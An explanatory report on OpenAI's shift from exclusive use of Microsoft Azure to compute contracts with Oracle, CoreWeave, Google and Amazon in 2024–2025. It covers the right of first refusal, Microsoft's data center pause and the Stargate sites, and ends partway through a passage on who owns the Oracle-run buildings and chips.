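# How OpenAI moved beyond Microsoft Azure for computing power, June 2024 to 2025

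## How was OpenAI tied to Azure, and what did the June 2024 Oracle deal change?

Until June 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got all its computing power from Azure, the cloud business of Microsoft, its largest investor. That month Microsoft agreed to an exception for Oracle, a smaller cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for a right of first refusal, which let it take new business before OpenAI could go to anyone else. It gave up that right in October 2025, in a settlement that also committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later, according to GeekWire, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

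### What OpenAI was buying

Compute is the industry's word for computing power, and in practice it mostly means specialised chips in data centers. These AI chips are less versatile than ordinary processors but very good at carrying out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer regulator, describes two uses for them. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it something. The two uses place different demands on a supplier. To train a large model, engineers network many thousands of chips so closely that they work as a single supercomputer. Inference consists of many small jobs, which a company can spread over several sites.

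Large data centers are usually measured by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts or, for the biggest, gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). In 2025 OpenAI signed a contract with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts, which the trade site TeckNexus likens to the output of two Hoover Dams, or enough for about four million American homes. By that rough estimate, one gigawatt could power close to 900,000 homes.

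### The bargain of 2019 to 2023

OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud before it moved to Azure. Details of the switch come from internal emails and slides made public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents. In August 2016, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory, Microsoft staff noted in a slide deck that it was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million of committed funds, and that the contract was up for renewal in September. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, contacted Sam Altman of OpenAI, and by the end of the month Altman had told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of compute over three years. Altman was annoyed with Amazon over contract terms, especially marketing commitments, and Musk slightly preferred Nadella to Amazon's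 Jeff Bezos. OpenAI made Azure its primary cloud in November 2016.

Azure was OpenAI's primary cloud provider, but not its only one. In 2017 OpenAI wanted a very large block of servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided they would lose too much money on it, so OpenAI took the project to Google.

Microsoft made its first large investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in July 2019. With that investment, it became OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" and its preferred partner for selling the technology (OpenAI, 2019). According to the joint press release, OpenAI would also move its existing services to Azure, and the two companies would build supercomputers together (Microsoft, 2019). In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but this became public only in January 2023, when Microsoft announced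 a third investment, of $10 billion. The three investments total about $13 billion. The FTC's staff put the total at $13.75 billion because they include another $750 million that the press reported in October 2024.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent fifteen months examining whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), is the most detailed public account of what Microsoft got for its money. The decision omits many figures and some whole clauses at the companies' request, but the outline of the 2023 agreement, which was to run for about eight years, is clear enough.

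Microsoft had to build and deliver a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy them and get all its other compute from Microsoft. Microsoft's right to be the only supplier of OpenAI's compute was its capacity exclusivity. Under a separate right, API exclusivity, OpenAI had to host its models and services, including its API, only on Azure. The API is the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. API exclusivity lasted more than a year longer than capacity exclusivity. Microsoft (2023) did not distinguish between the two when it announced that Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services", and there was little reason to do so at the time.

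Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the same rights itself. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches human abilities in every area. Each company also received a share of the revenue the other earned from selling OpenAI's technology.

Exclusivity was a large part of the deal's appeal to Microsoft. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return. FTC staff found that the three partnerships they studied between cloud companies and AI developers also brought revenue to the investor's cloud business. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, so much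 of the money returned to the investor. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had also given OpenAI reduced prices on computing early on.

By February 2026, Microsoft had given up capacity exclusivity, which governed where OpenAI computes, but kept API exclusivity, which governed where customers can buy access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI was therefore free to rent as many of Amazon's servers as it liked. When it announced a wider partnership with Amazon that month, Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint statement explaining how the partnership affected their existing terms (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI could go on committing to compute elsewhere, but any "stateless" API call to an OpenAI model (a self-contained request, for which the server keeps no memory of earlier ones) would run on Azure, even if it came out of the Amazon partnership. Even if OpenAI had trained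 a model on Amazon's servers, a developer who made such a call to it through Amazon would have received the answer from a Microsoft data center.

The CMA found that Microsoft's hold over compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

### The shortage

OpenAI had been short of compute since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In mid-January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity". Two weeks later he said that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most the servers could take, and that 50 million people had been turned away when they tried to sign up.

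In the autumn of 2023, Altman asked Nadella for billions of dollars more. Metz, Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, a New York Times report based on interviews with 19 people, write that Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after OpenAI's board fired Altman that November and rehired him within days. OpenAI kept asking for more money and computing power over the following months, and Microsoft refused. OpenAI kept asking because it expected its computing needs to be expensive. According to longer extracts from the same report in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*, it forecast computing costs of at least $5.4 billion through the end of 2024 and about $37.5 billion a year by 2029.

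Microsoft was still building fast. Its capital spending reached $19 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and Hood attributed nearly all of it to cloud and AI. But a data center needs land, permits, a building, power and cooling before anyone can install a chip, so much of what Microsoft spent in 2024 could help OpenAI only later. In the largest block of new capacity, Microsoft aimed to give OpenAI access to about 300,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, the GB200, at sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. Altman asked Microsoft to speed up the Wisconsin project, but at best it would partly open in the second half of 2025, more than a year after OpenAI went looking for help.

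Microsoft also needed computing power for its own AI teams. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in court in May 2026 that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing resources from its own researchers.

It is hard to tell whether Microsoft broke any promise. The CMA records that by 2024 the companies had to enter compute agreements beyond the 2023 contract, but it redacted the reason, along with the supercomputers' sizes and delivery dates. OpenAI's demand may simply have outgrown the contract, which the two sides began negotiating in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

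### The agreement of June 11, 2024

On June 11, 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it was joining with Microsoft and OpenAI "to extend the Microsoft Azure AI platform to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure" and give OpenAI more computing capacity. Oracle provided computers with AI chips, and Microsoft provided the software that operates them. OpenAI would keep using the Azure platform, but some of its work would now run on Oracle's hardware.

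The New York Times reported that the deal was worth roughly $10 billion, citing two people familiar with it. None of the three companies gave a figure in the announcement. If the estimate is right, the contract was worth nearly twice what OpenAI expected to spend on computing through the end of that year.

Accounts differ on who signed with whom. The New York Times reported, with confirmation from six people, that Microsoft agreed to an exception in OpenAI's contract that allowed OpenAI to sign with Oracle. According to Data Center Dynamics, The Information reported that Microsoft would technically rent the servers from Oracle and then provide them to OpenAI, which let Microsoft keep calling itself OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider even though it was not deeply involved in the project. Two details support The Information's version, or at least some contract involving Microsoft as an intermediary.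 Oracle announced the deal as an extension of Azure, and according to The Decoder's summary, the deal still counted toward Microsoft's Azure revenue. The accounts may both be true if OpenAI negotiated and committed to the purchase while the servers reached it through Microsoft. Both rely on anonymous sources, but the disagreement matters less because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use Oracle's machines in either version.

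The announcement caused some confusion about whether OpenAI would train its next model at Oracle. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, spoke in it of a race to build the world's greatest large language model, and Oracle advertised clusters of up to 64,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training such models (the product's maximum size, not the size of OpenAI's order). OpenAI posted a correction almost at once, which MSPoweruser's *OpenAI clarifies that Microsoft stays its primary cloud platform* reproduces. It said the cloud relationship with Microsoft was "unchanged". OpenAI would use the Azure platform on Oracle's infrastructure for "inference and other needs", while all pre-training of its frontier models (its most advanced ones) stayed on supercomputers built with Microsoft. Pre-training is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power, because the model learns from an enormous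 body of text or other data. "Other needs" could cover research, or the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model that has already learned the basics.

The June 2024 deal let OpenAI use one named supplier, Oracle, but gave it no general right to use others. OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft again before adding another. The work that most needed a supercomputer did not move to Oracle. Microsoft's software ran on the Oracle machines, and Microsoft booked revenue from them. Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI* therefore overstates the change in saying that Microsoft was reportedly no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud partner. The CMA, which had seen the contracts, dates the change in exclusivity to January 2025 and does not mention the June agreement as a turning point. Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's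 exclusive compute supplier in practice" only in a submission of January 13, 2025, when the new terms were about to become public.

The June 2024 deal did not change Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API. Oracle gained OpenAI as a tenant but no OpenAI products to sell to its own customers. Two years later, in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers would soon be able to spend their Oracle credits on its models. Microsoft had agreed some weeks earlier to open OpenAI's products to every cloud.

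The Oracle exception showed that OpenAI could run part of its work in another company's data center. It also gave Oracle a reason to build for OpenAI at a scale Microsoft was not reaching as soon as OpenAI wanted.

### The complaints of October 2024

The Oracle deal did not satisfy OpenAI for long. After the company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Microsoft, its leaders told staff that they would look more widely for computing power. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said that OpenAI would take a larger part in finding data centers and chips. She had already told shareholders that Microsoft was moving too slowly. Altman worried about Musk's company xAI, which had built a giant cluster of chips in Memphis very quickly and planned to release its next model, Grok 3, by the end of the year. He feared that Microsoft would not deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to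 stay ahead.

Some OpenAI staff complained that if a rival reached human-level AI first, Microsoft would be to blame for withholding computing power, according to extracts on Slashdot. Altman publicly credited Microsoft, telling the New York Times that its "vast compute resources" had been essential to OpenAI's research.

These complaints came from one side, while OpenAI was trying to renegotiate its contract. It had spent a year seeking more compute at a lower price, and a story about a slow supplier helped with both. In the weeks before the New York Times report, Microsoft agreed to charge less for computing power under a future contract, as Thurrott notes. But the Wisconsin timetable was real, and Microsoft was willing to let a competitor's hardware into the arrangement in June, which it had little reason to do if it could have met the demand alone.

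By the time the grievances reached the press, Microsoft and OpenAI had made substantial progress toward a new agreement. The CMA's account of the right of first refusal, which Microsoft announced in January 2025, cites submissions that Microsoft made on October 15, 2024 and OpenAI made two days later. Meanwhile, OpenAI was in talks with Oracle to rent an entire data center under construction in Abilene, Texas.

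## How did the right of first refusal work, and why did Microsoft agree to it?

Renting a whole data center from Oracle went well beyond the exception of June 2024. The terms that allowed it became public on January 21, 2025, when Microsoft published a short blog post on how its contract with OpenAI had changed. The same day, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States.

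### The terms of January 21, 2025

The deal that let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere also included a promise to buy more from Microsoft. Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had recently made "a new, large Azure commitment", which would support all of OpenAI's products as well as training, but gave no amount. According to the CMA, which redacted the quantities, OpenAI agreed both to buy additional compute and to contract for Microsoft's supercomputers.

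Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. The change did not release OpenAI from its existing commitments to buy compute.

Microsoft also approved OpenAI's "ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training of models", which included buying capacity from other companies. The CMA describes this permission as a set of waivers covering third-party capacity and says they made Stargate possible. It adds that OpenAI had to use a certain amount of this compute primarily for training, so Microsoft's reference to training was at least partly a condition of its approval.

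Other parts of the agreement were to stay the same to 2030. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology in products such as its Copilot assistants, the two companies kept sharing revenue in both directions, and the API stayed exclusive to Azure. Oracle could house the computers that trained a model, but not the ones that served it through the API. Nellis and Hu's *Microsoft relaxes data center grip on OpenAI amid $500 billion joint venture* describes the API as the main way that developers and business customers buy OpenAI's services.

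By January 2025, training was the main work OpenAI could move away from Microsoft, a reversal from June 2024, when pre-training had to stay there.

Microsoft gave no reason for the switch in its announcement. One plausible reason is that training is expensive and earns nothing until the model is sold, whereas every API call on Azure brought Microsoft revenue. Nadella reasoned similarly in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said Microsoft had been increasing OpenAI's training capacity tenfold every 18 months, but that being able to serve the models around the world mattered more, because income from customers would pay for further building.

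### A request for one gigawatt

Suppose that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI wanted one gigawatt of new capacity. It would first have had to tell Microsoft, which could have agreed to supply the whole gigawatt or declined. Microsoft could probably also have supplied part of it, since the CMA writes that OpenAI was free to go to third parties for "any shortfall". If Microsoft had offered 400 megawatts, OpenAI could have signed with Oracle or anyone else for the other 600. It could have used those 600 megawatts to train models or run ChatGPT, but not to run the API.

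The waivers for research and training seem to have given OpenAI a second way to use outside suppliers. Microsoft had already consented to this, up to an undisclosed amount. It is unclear whether OpenAI still had to offer Microsoft each of those projects first.

The right of first refusal let OpenAI buy compute from a competitor if Microsoft declined to provide it. Under the 2023 contract, OpenAI could not do so unless Microsoft granted an exception, as it did for Oracle.

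Neither company disclosed key terms that would show how strong the right was, including how long Microsoft had to answer, whether it had to match a rival's price or delivery date, and which purchases were exempt. The CMA mentioned "important limitations" on OpenAI's new freedom and tied the right to particular contract years, but it redacted both the limitations and the years.

Such details can decide who benefits. *If you are offered the Right of First Refusal, should you accept?* (Grosskopf and Roth, 2009) uses as its main example the American television network NBC, which held a right of first refusal over the comedy *Frasier* when its contract with the producer, Paramount, ran out in 2001. The two companies had a month to negotiate only with each other. If they failed to agree, Paramount had to make NBC a last offer, and if NBC turned that down, Paramount could sell to another network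 at the same price or higher. If Paramount wanted to accept less, NBC had ten days to match the lower price.

Grosskopf and Roth found that a right like this, which can be used both before and after rivals are approached, may hurt its holder. Paramount could open with a high price. If NBC refused, a rival network knew that any lower bid would only return the show to NBC, so it had to pay the high price or drop out. That made Paramount's threat to sell elsewhere more credible and strengthened its bargaining position against NBC. The economists modelled this as a game in which an owner and two possible buyers bargain over 25 tokens. In theory, the right did not help a holder who was already in a weak position, and it hurt one who would otherwise have done well. In their laboratory experiment, the exact sums differed from the theory, but the right shifted results in the predicted direction.

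A simpler kind lets the holder wait until a third party has made a deal and then take its place. *First-Purchase Rights* (Kahan, Leshem and Sundaram, 2012) reserves the name "right of first refusal" for this kind. It uses "right of first offer" where the owner must go to the holder first and may not afterwards give anyone else better terms. Microsoft's right looks closer to a right of first offer, despite its name, because the published descriptions have Microsoft choosing before OpenAI turns to other suppliers. But without seeing the clause on matching, outsiders can't be sure that Microsoft didn't also get a second chance after another supplier had made a deal.

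### Did the right keep rivals away?

Economists and lawyers have long suspected that rights of first refusal discourage bidders, because preparing a bid costs money and the holder may take the deal at the last moment. Walker (1999), in *Rethinking Rights of First Refusal*, argues that this makes the right costly for the people who sign it, and that partners in joint ventures must want it for another reason, to stop any one of them from leaving on its own. In Choi's (2009) model, set out in *A Rent Extraction Theory of Right of First Refusal*, the right instead raises the two signatories' joint profit at the third party's expense.

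The same reasoning applies to the companies that wanted to supply OpenAI, even though OpenAI was a buyer rather than a seller. To bid to supply a gigawatt of computing capacity, a cloud company has to find land, electricity, chips and financing, and it would hesitate to do so if Microsoft could then take the contract.

There is little sign that this happened. Oracle signed for far more in 2025 than it had the year before, and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips, also won large contracts. In October 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had budgeted $450 billion for servers through 2030 and planned to spend more of it with Microsoft's rivals than with Microsoft. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn's summary of the report, *What is "cunning and shrewd" Microsoft thinking while watching OpenAI support Oracle?* (2025), gives Microsoft's expected share as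 about $135 billion, or 30 percent.

The right of first refusal probably did not deter Oracle because bidders could see that Microsoft did not want the work. Such a right deters bidders only if they expect the holder to use it. According to Wallstreetcn, Microsoft cleared a second round of talks between OpenAI and Oracle in December 2024, seven months before the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Oracle could therefore prepare its largest bid with little fear of losing the deal to Microsoft. The contracts OpenAI signed do not show whether other suppliers stayed away or whether Oracle charged more for the risk.

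Walker's other point fits better. Along with the new Azure commitment and the API clause, the right made OpenAI's departure gradual and kept Microsoft informed of each step. Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025.

### When the two companies agreed

The agreement was announced in January 2025 but was reached earlier. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, Altman asked Microsoft in the summer of 2024 to let him negotiate with other cloud providers. Hood's finance team, on Nadella's instructions, then agreed with OpenAI's Friar that Microsoft could either meet OpenAI's needs or let it look elsewhere.

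That account came out more than a year after the event and relies on unnamed insiders, but earlier evidence supports it. Siegler, in *OpenAI's Space Race*, quotes an October 2024 report by The Information in which a person who knew the contract said it already contained a provision giving OpenAI room for outside deals. The submissions the CMA cites for the new terms also date from that month. The companies had therefore settled at least the outline by mid-October 2024. They may have signed the final text later, since the CMA wrote in March 2025 that the terms had changed "recently".

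Wallstreetcn's July 2024 date for the first Texas contract is less convincing because, according to other reporting, OpenAI was still in talks over the Abilene site that October. July may be the date of a preliminary agreement.

Wallstreetcn also conflicts with the January terms on a more important point when it writes that Microsoft remained the only cloud company supplying OpenAI with supercomputers for training. Deep News' *What Is Microsoft Thinking as OpenAI Backs Oracle?* (2025) makes the same claim, but the two articles match almost paragraph for paragraph and probably come from one Chinese text, so the second adds little support.

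The claim cannot be right as a description of the contract. Microsoft had publicly allowed outside capacity "primarily" for research and training, and the CMA found that OpenAI had to use some of it mainly for training. By April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, OpenAI had shifted much of its training infrastructure to Oracle and the developer Crusoe in Texas. The claim may originally have described which machines were already running. The Texas site began operating only in September 2025, and until then most of OpenAI's large training clusters could well have been Microsoft's. OpenAI had also just committed itself to more Microsoft supercomputers, and someone summarizing that commitment could easily have misreported it as a promise to use no others.

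### The pause in building

Microsoft slowed its own expansion around the time it agreed to let OpenAI look elsewhere. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Microsoft took more than 60 percent of all newly leased data center capacity between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, after which it stopped signing leases.

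Newspapers reported in early 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled two gigawatts of leases. According to Patel and colleagues, Microsoft had abandoned well over two gigawatts, but these were non-binding letters of intent. It kept about five gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. More important in the short term, it froze 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction planned for 2025 and 2026.

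Microsoft confirmed some of this. It revealed in December 2024 that it was pausing the later phases of a large project in Wisconsin, where it was also building for OpenAI, and in April 2025 it halted a $1 billion project in Ohio. Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, wrote that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*, Associated Press). Microsoft still kept to its plan to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. According to The Decoder, more of the money was going into chips, while construction of its own data centers was likely to stay flat or fall slightly.

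According to SemiAnalysis's November 2025 article *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), Microsoft would have built over 3.5 gigawatts more capacity by 2028 without the pause. This figure is larger than the earlier one, but it also covers a longer period. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave took over sites that Microsoft had given up.

### Restraint

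Microsoft says it chose not to build everything OpenAI asked for. Wallstreetcn reports that Hood and her team warned repeatedly that Microsoft might never recover the cost. Altman wanted several more gigawatts, which would have required hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and power. At one meeting, Microsoft executive Jon Tinter asked what the company should do if OpenAI eventually needed hundreds of gigawatts, at a cost of trillions of dollars. OpenAI's team answered that Microsoft could build that capacity or let a willing supplier do it.

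Nadella gave further reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company", he said, especially one that would eventually build its own data centers. He also worried about buying too much of one generation of chips. Nvidia was releasing new generations faster, each with different power and cooling needs, and a company that built several gigawatts at once could spend four or five years writing off outdated equipment. He also wanted data centers near customers in many countries, partly because European rules limit where customers' data may go.

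Microsoft had reason to fear depending on one customer. SemiAnalysis, which is generally critical of Microsoft, calculates that OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years if Microsoft had taken all its contracts. Those contracts would also have earned lower returns than Microsoft's overall business. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Oracle earns about 20 percent on the capital it invests in AI, compared with 35 to 40 percent for Microsoft as a whole. They add that, once OpenAI's revenue share is excluded, Microsoft's AI business does not do much better than Oracle's.

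Regulators gave Microsoft another reason to loosen its hold. According to Wallstreetcn, Nadella was sensitive to accusations that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, while authorities on both sides of the Atlantic were examining the partnership. The new terms helped with at least one of them, the CMA, which closed its inquiry on March 5, 2025, six weeks after the announcement. In explaining why Microsoft did not control OpenAI, the CMA pointed particularly to changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. The CMA's decision is good evidence that Microsoft benefited from the new terms, but weaker evidence of why it agreed to them. OpenAI had been pressing for more compute for its own reasons, and the CMA still found that Microsoft could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence".

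### Poor execution

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put more of the blame on Microsoft's slow construction. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running in November 2025, more than two years after groundbreaking. Oracle's Abilene site broke ground in May 2024 and began operating about 16 months later, in September 2025. A planned 1.5-gigawatt expansion in Wisconsin could not get its full power supply before mid-2027, a year after Abilene was due to pass one gigawatt. They conclude that OpenAI had no choice but to find other suppliers.

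According to Wallstreetcn, contractors in Wisconsin had poured concrete unevenly, which delayed the work by several months. In mid-2024 Altman asked Walsh why the work could not go faster and suggested taking the matter to Nadella. She replied that the causes were outside Microsoft's control. Wallstreetcn also reported that Azure executives privately believed no cloud company could deliver what OpenAI wanted in the time it wanted. Abilene's quick start suggests that they underestimated their competitors, at least for the first buildings.

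SemiAnalysis estimates that the business Microsoft lost was worth about $150 billion in gross profit, based on more than $420 billion of contracts that OpenAI signed with Oracle over twelve months. Spread over five years, that is $30 billion a year. The firm says this would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by over 18 percent, but $30 billion is only about 15 percent of that figure. The estimate assumes that Oracle would deliver all the capacity, most of which did not yet exist, that OpenAI would pay for it, and that Microsoft could have earned the same margin.

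### Which explanation fits better?

Slow construction explains why OpenAI wanted to leave, but it doesn't explain as well why Microsoft let it. Leasing buildings from other companies was the quickest way around Microsoft's own delays, and trouble with concrete in Wisconsin was no reason to stop leasing. Microsoft could have built more but decided against it. Patel and colleagues found that the frozen sites already had electricity and all the necessary approvals, and they called the slowdown deliberate.

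Microsoft's slowdown may have been partly a result of its agreement to share OpenAI as a customer, as well as a reason for it. Microsoft had expanded largely to serve OpenAI, so it needed less space after the agreement. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis also found weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products, which would have been a reason to slow down regardless of what OpenAI did.

It is harder to say whether the decision was a good one. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who joined the podcast interview, asked Nadella why Microsoft had not simply built the 3.5 gigawatts and used them for its other customers. Nadella replied that he might want the capacity in another country or a year later. But by then Microsoft was renting chips from smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, which SemiAnalysis regards as the worst way to get capacity because the supplier keeps part of the profit.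 In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella denied having underinvested but conceded that Microsoft was short of supply and was turning away young AI companies. He was defending his own record in both interviews. The shortage suggests that Microsoft misjudged total demand, even if it was right to limit its exposure to OpenAI.

It did not limit that exposure for long. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted business it had not yet delivered, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI, according to MarketBeat. That is roughly $280 billion, most of which would come from the $250 billion Azure commitment of October 2025.

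## What did OpenAI buy from CoreWeave and Oracle?

In March 2025, OpenAI signed its first large contract under the new terms with CoreWeave, a specialist in AI chips, about seven weeks after Microsoft published the terms. That summer, OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from Oracle for a reported $300 billion, about 25 times the price of the first CoreWeave contract.

### CoreWeave and Google

On March 10, CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would buy up to $11.9 billion of computing capacity to train models and run them for users. Over the contract's five years, that averages at most $2.4 billion a year. CoreWeave's entire revenue in 2024 was $1.9 billion, according to its *Prospectus*, published later that month for its initial public offering.

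OpenAI was already using CoreWeave's servers before the March contract. In a video for prospective shareholders, quoted in Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025), Altman called CoreWeave "one of our earliest and largest compute partners". For most of that partnership, OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft, so it probably used CoreWeave's servers through Microsoft. Microsoft was CoreWeave's main customer, with 62 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia-Backed CoreWeave's IPO Comes In Below Expectations At $40 Per Share*. Under the March contract, OpenAI bought from CoreWeave directly.

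The deal also made OpenAI a shareholder in CoreWeave. OpenAI paid no cash for its shares, although Fidelity describes the arrangement as a plan to "invest" $350 million. According to the prospectus, CoreWeave would issue OpenAI 8.75 million shares, worth $350 million at the offering price of $40. The shares were part of the service contract, and CoreWeave had to subtract their value from the revenue it reported on that contract. In effect, they were a discount of about 3 percent if OpenAI bought the full $11.9 billion. The contract fixed the total value of the shares, so OpenAI received more of them because the offering price was lower than hoped. Its stake was about 1.9 percent, and CoreWeave's three founders kept almost 80 percent of the votes.

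People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Microsoft had an option to buy nearly $12 billion more in capacity from CoreWeave but declined it, and that OpenAI then took the contract. Earlier in March, the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft had "walked away from some of its commitments" to CoreWeave, which CoreWeave disputed. Semafor's account is consistent with CoreWeave's denial, because declining an option does not break a commitment.

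Microsoft's option came from an arrangement with CoreWeave, while its right of first refusal came from its contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft passed up the option, CoreWeave could sell the capacity to another customer. OpenAI could buy it only if Microsoft also declined to supply OpenAI itself, or if the purchase fell under Microsoft's waivers for research and training. Neither company has disclosed which condition was met.

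OpenAI bought more from CoreWeave, adding up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, which brought the total to as much as $22.4 billion. These orders made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft but tied it more closely to OpenAI, which was losing money. CoreWeave had itself lost $863 million in 2024 and owed about $7.9 billion.

Google was a less obvious supplier, since its Gemini models compete with OpenAI's. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the two companies had completed a cloud agreement in May, after OpenAI's ties to Microsoft had delayed the talks. In July, OpenAI added Google to its public list of companies that help run ChatGPT. Neither company disclosed the price or the amount of computing capacity. OpenAI said it had no plans to use Google's own AI chips on a large scale, so it was presumably renting Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

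### Abilene and the launch of Stargate

CoreWeave and Google sold OpenAI space in their existing networks of data centers. Oracle's business with OpenAI is mainly in new campuses, the first of which is in Abilene, Texas. The developer, Crusoe, is constructing eight buildings there for Oracle and OpenAI, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The original plan for the site was a cryptocurrency mine, according to the Associated Press report *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026).

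Construction had been going on for eight months when President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025. OpenAI and its partners promised to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American capacity over four years. Musk replied that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, and Altman invited him to come and see the construction. *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025) argued that both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money but the first computing cluster was under construction. According to the paper, only this first phase was certain, and it accounted for just part of the $100 billion that the partners had committed. Stargate therefore began largely as a new name for a project that Oracle and Crusoe had already started.

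OpenAI soon broadened its use of the name. Its *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published that July, uses "Stargate" for the company's whole "AI infrastructure platform", including its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Some of Microsoft's cloud services could also count. A gigawatt "of Stargate" may therefore be capacity that OpenAI rents, so progress toward 10 gigawatts does not show that the partners have together invested close to $500 billion.

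Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to Abilene in June 2025, and by late July OpenAI was using them for early training and inference. SemiAnalysis says operations began in September. It may be counting from when a whole building opened, since OpenAI wrote in July that only parts of the site were running.

### The 4.5-gigawatt contract

On June 30, 2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year "starting in FY28" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Oracle did not name the customer. Reports differ on when the revenue was to start, probably because some mistook Oracle's fiscal year for a calendar year. Fiscal 2028 begins in June 2027. *Oracle Cloud signs large cloud infrastructure win; digging into RPO pipeline* (Shih, 2025) puts the start in late 2027.

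Three weeks later, on July 22, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they would develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in addition to Abilene. Abilene and the new sites would together hold more than two million chips. The companies gave no price, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was the contract in Oracle's filing. In September the newspaper reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years, beginning in 2027.

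That is an average of $60 billion a year, twice the figure in the filing. Oracle's accounts support the larger sum. Oracle (2025) reported $138 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn at the end of May 2025, and $455 billion three months later. Few customers other than OpenAI could have accounted for most of that $317 billion increase. The contract is not public, but the $30 billion may describe the first year, before all the capacity is running, in which case later years would have to average more than $67 billion. Or OpenAI may have enlarged its order after June.

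In September 2025 the Stargate partners named five new sites. Oracle would develop three of them: one in Shackelford County, Texas; one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and one at a Midwestern location later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. The other two, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, were SoftBank projects. Another Oracle site, in Michigan, followed in October.

### Who owns the buildings and the chips

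OpenAI owns very little at the Oracle sites. The New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter, shows how the arrangement works:

1. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, builds the data center and leases it to Oracle. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, and Oracle has to pay the cost of the debt, according to a source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).
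2. Oracle is responsible for securing electricity. It also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.
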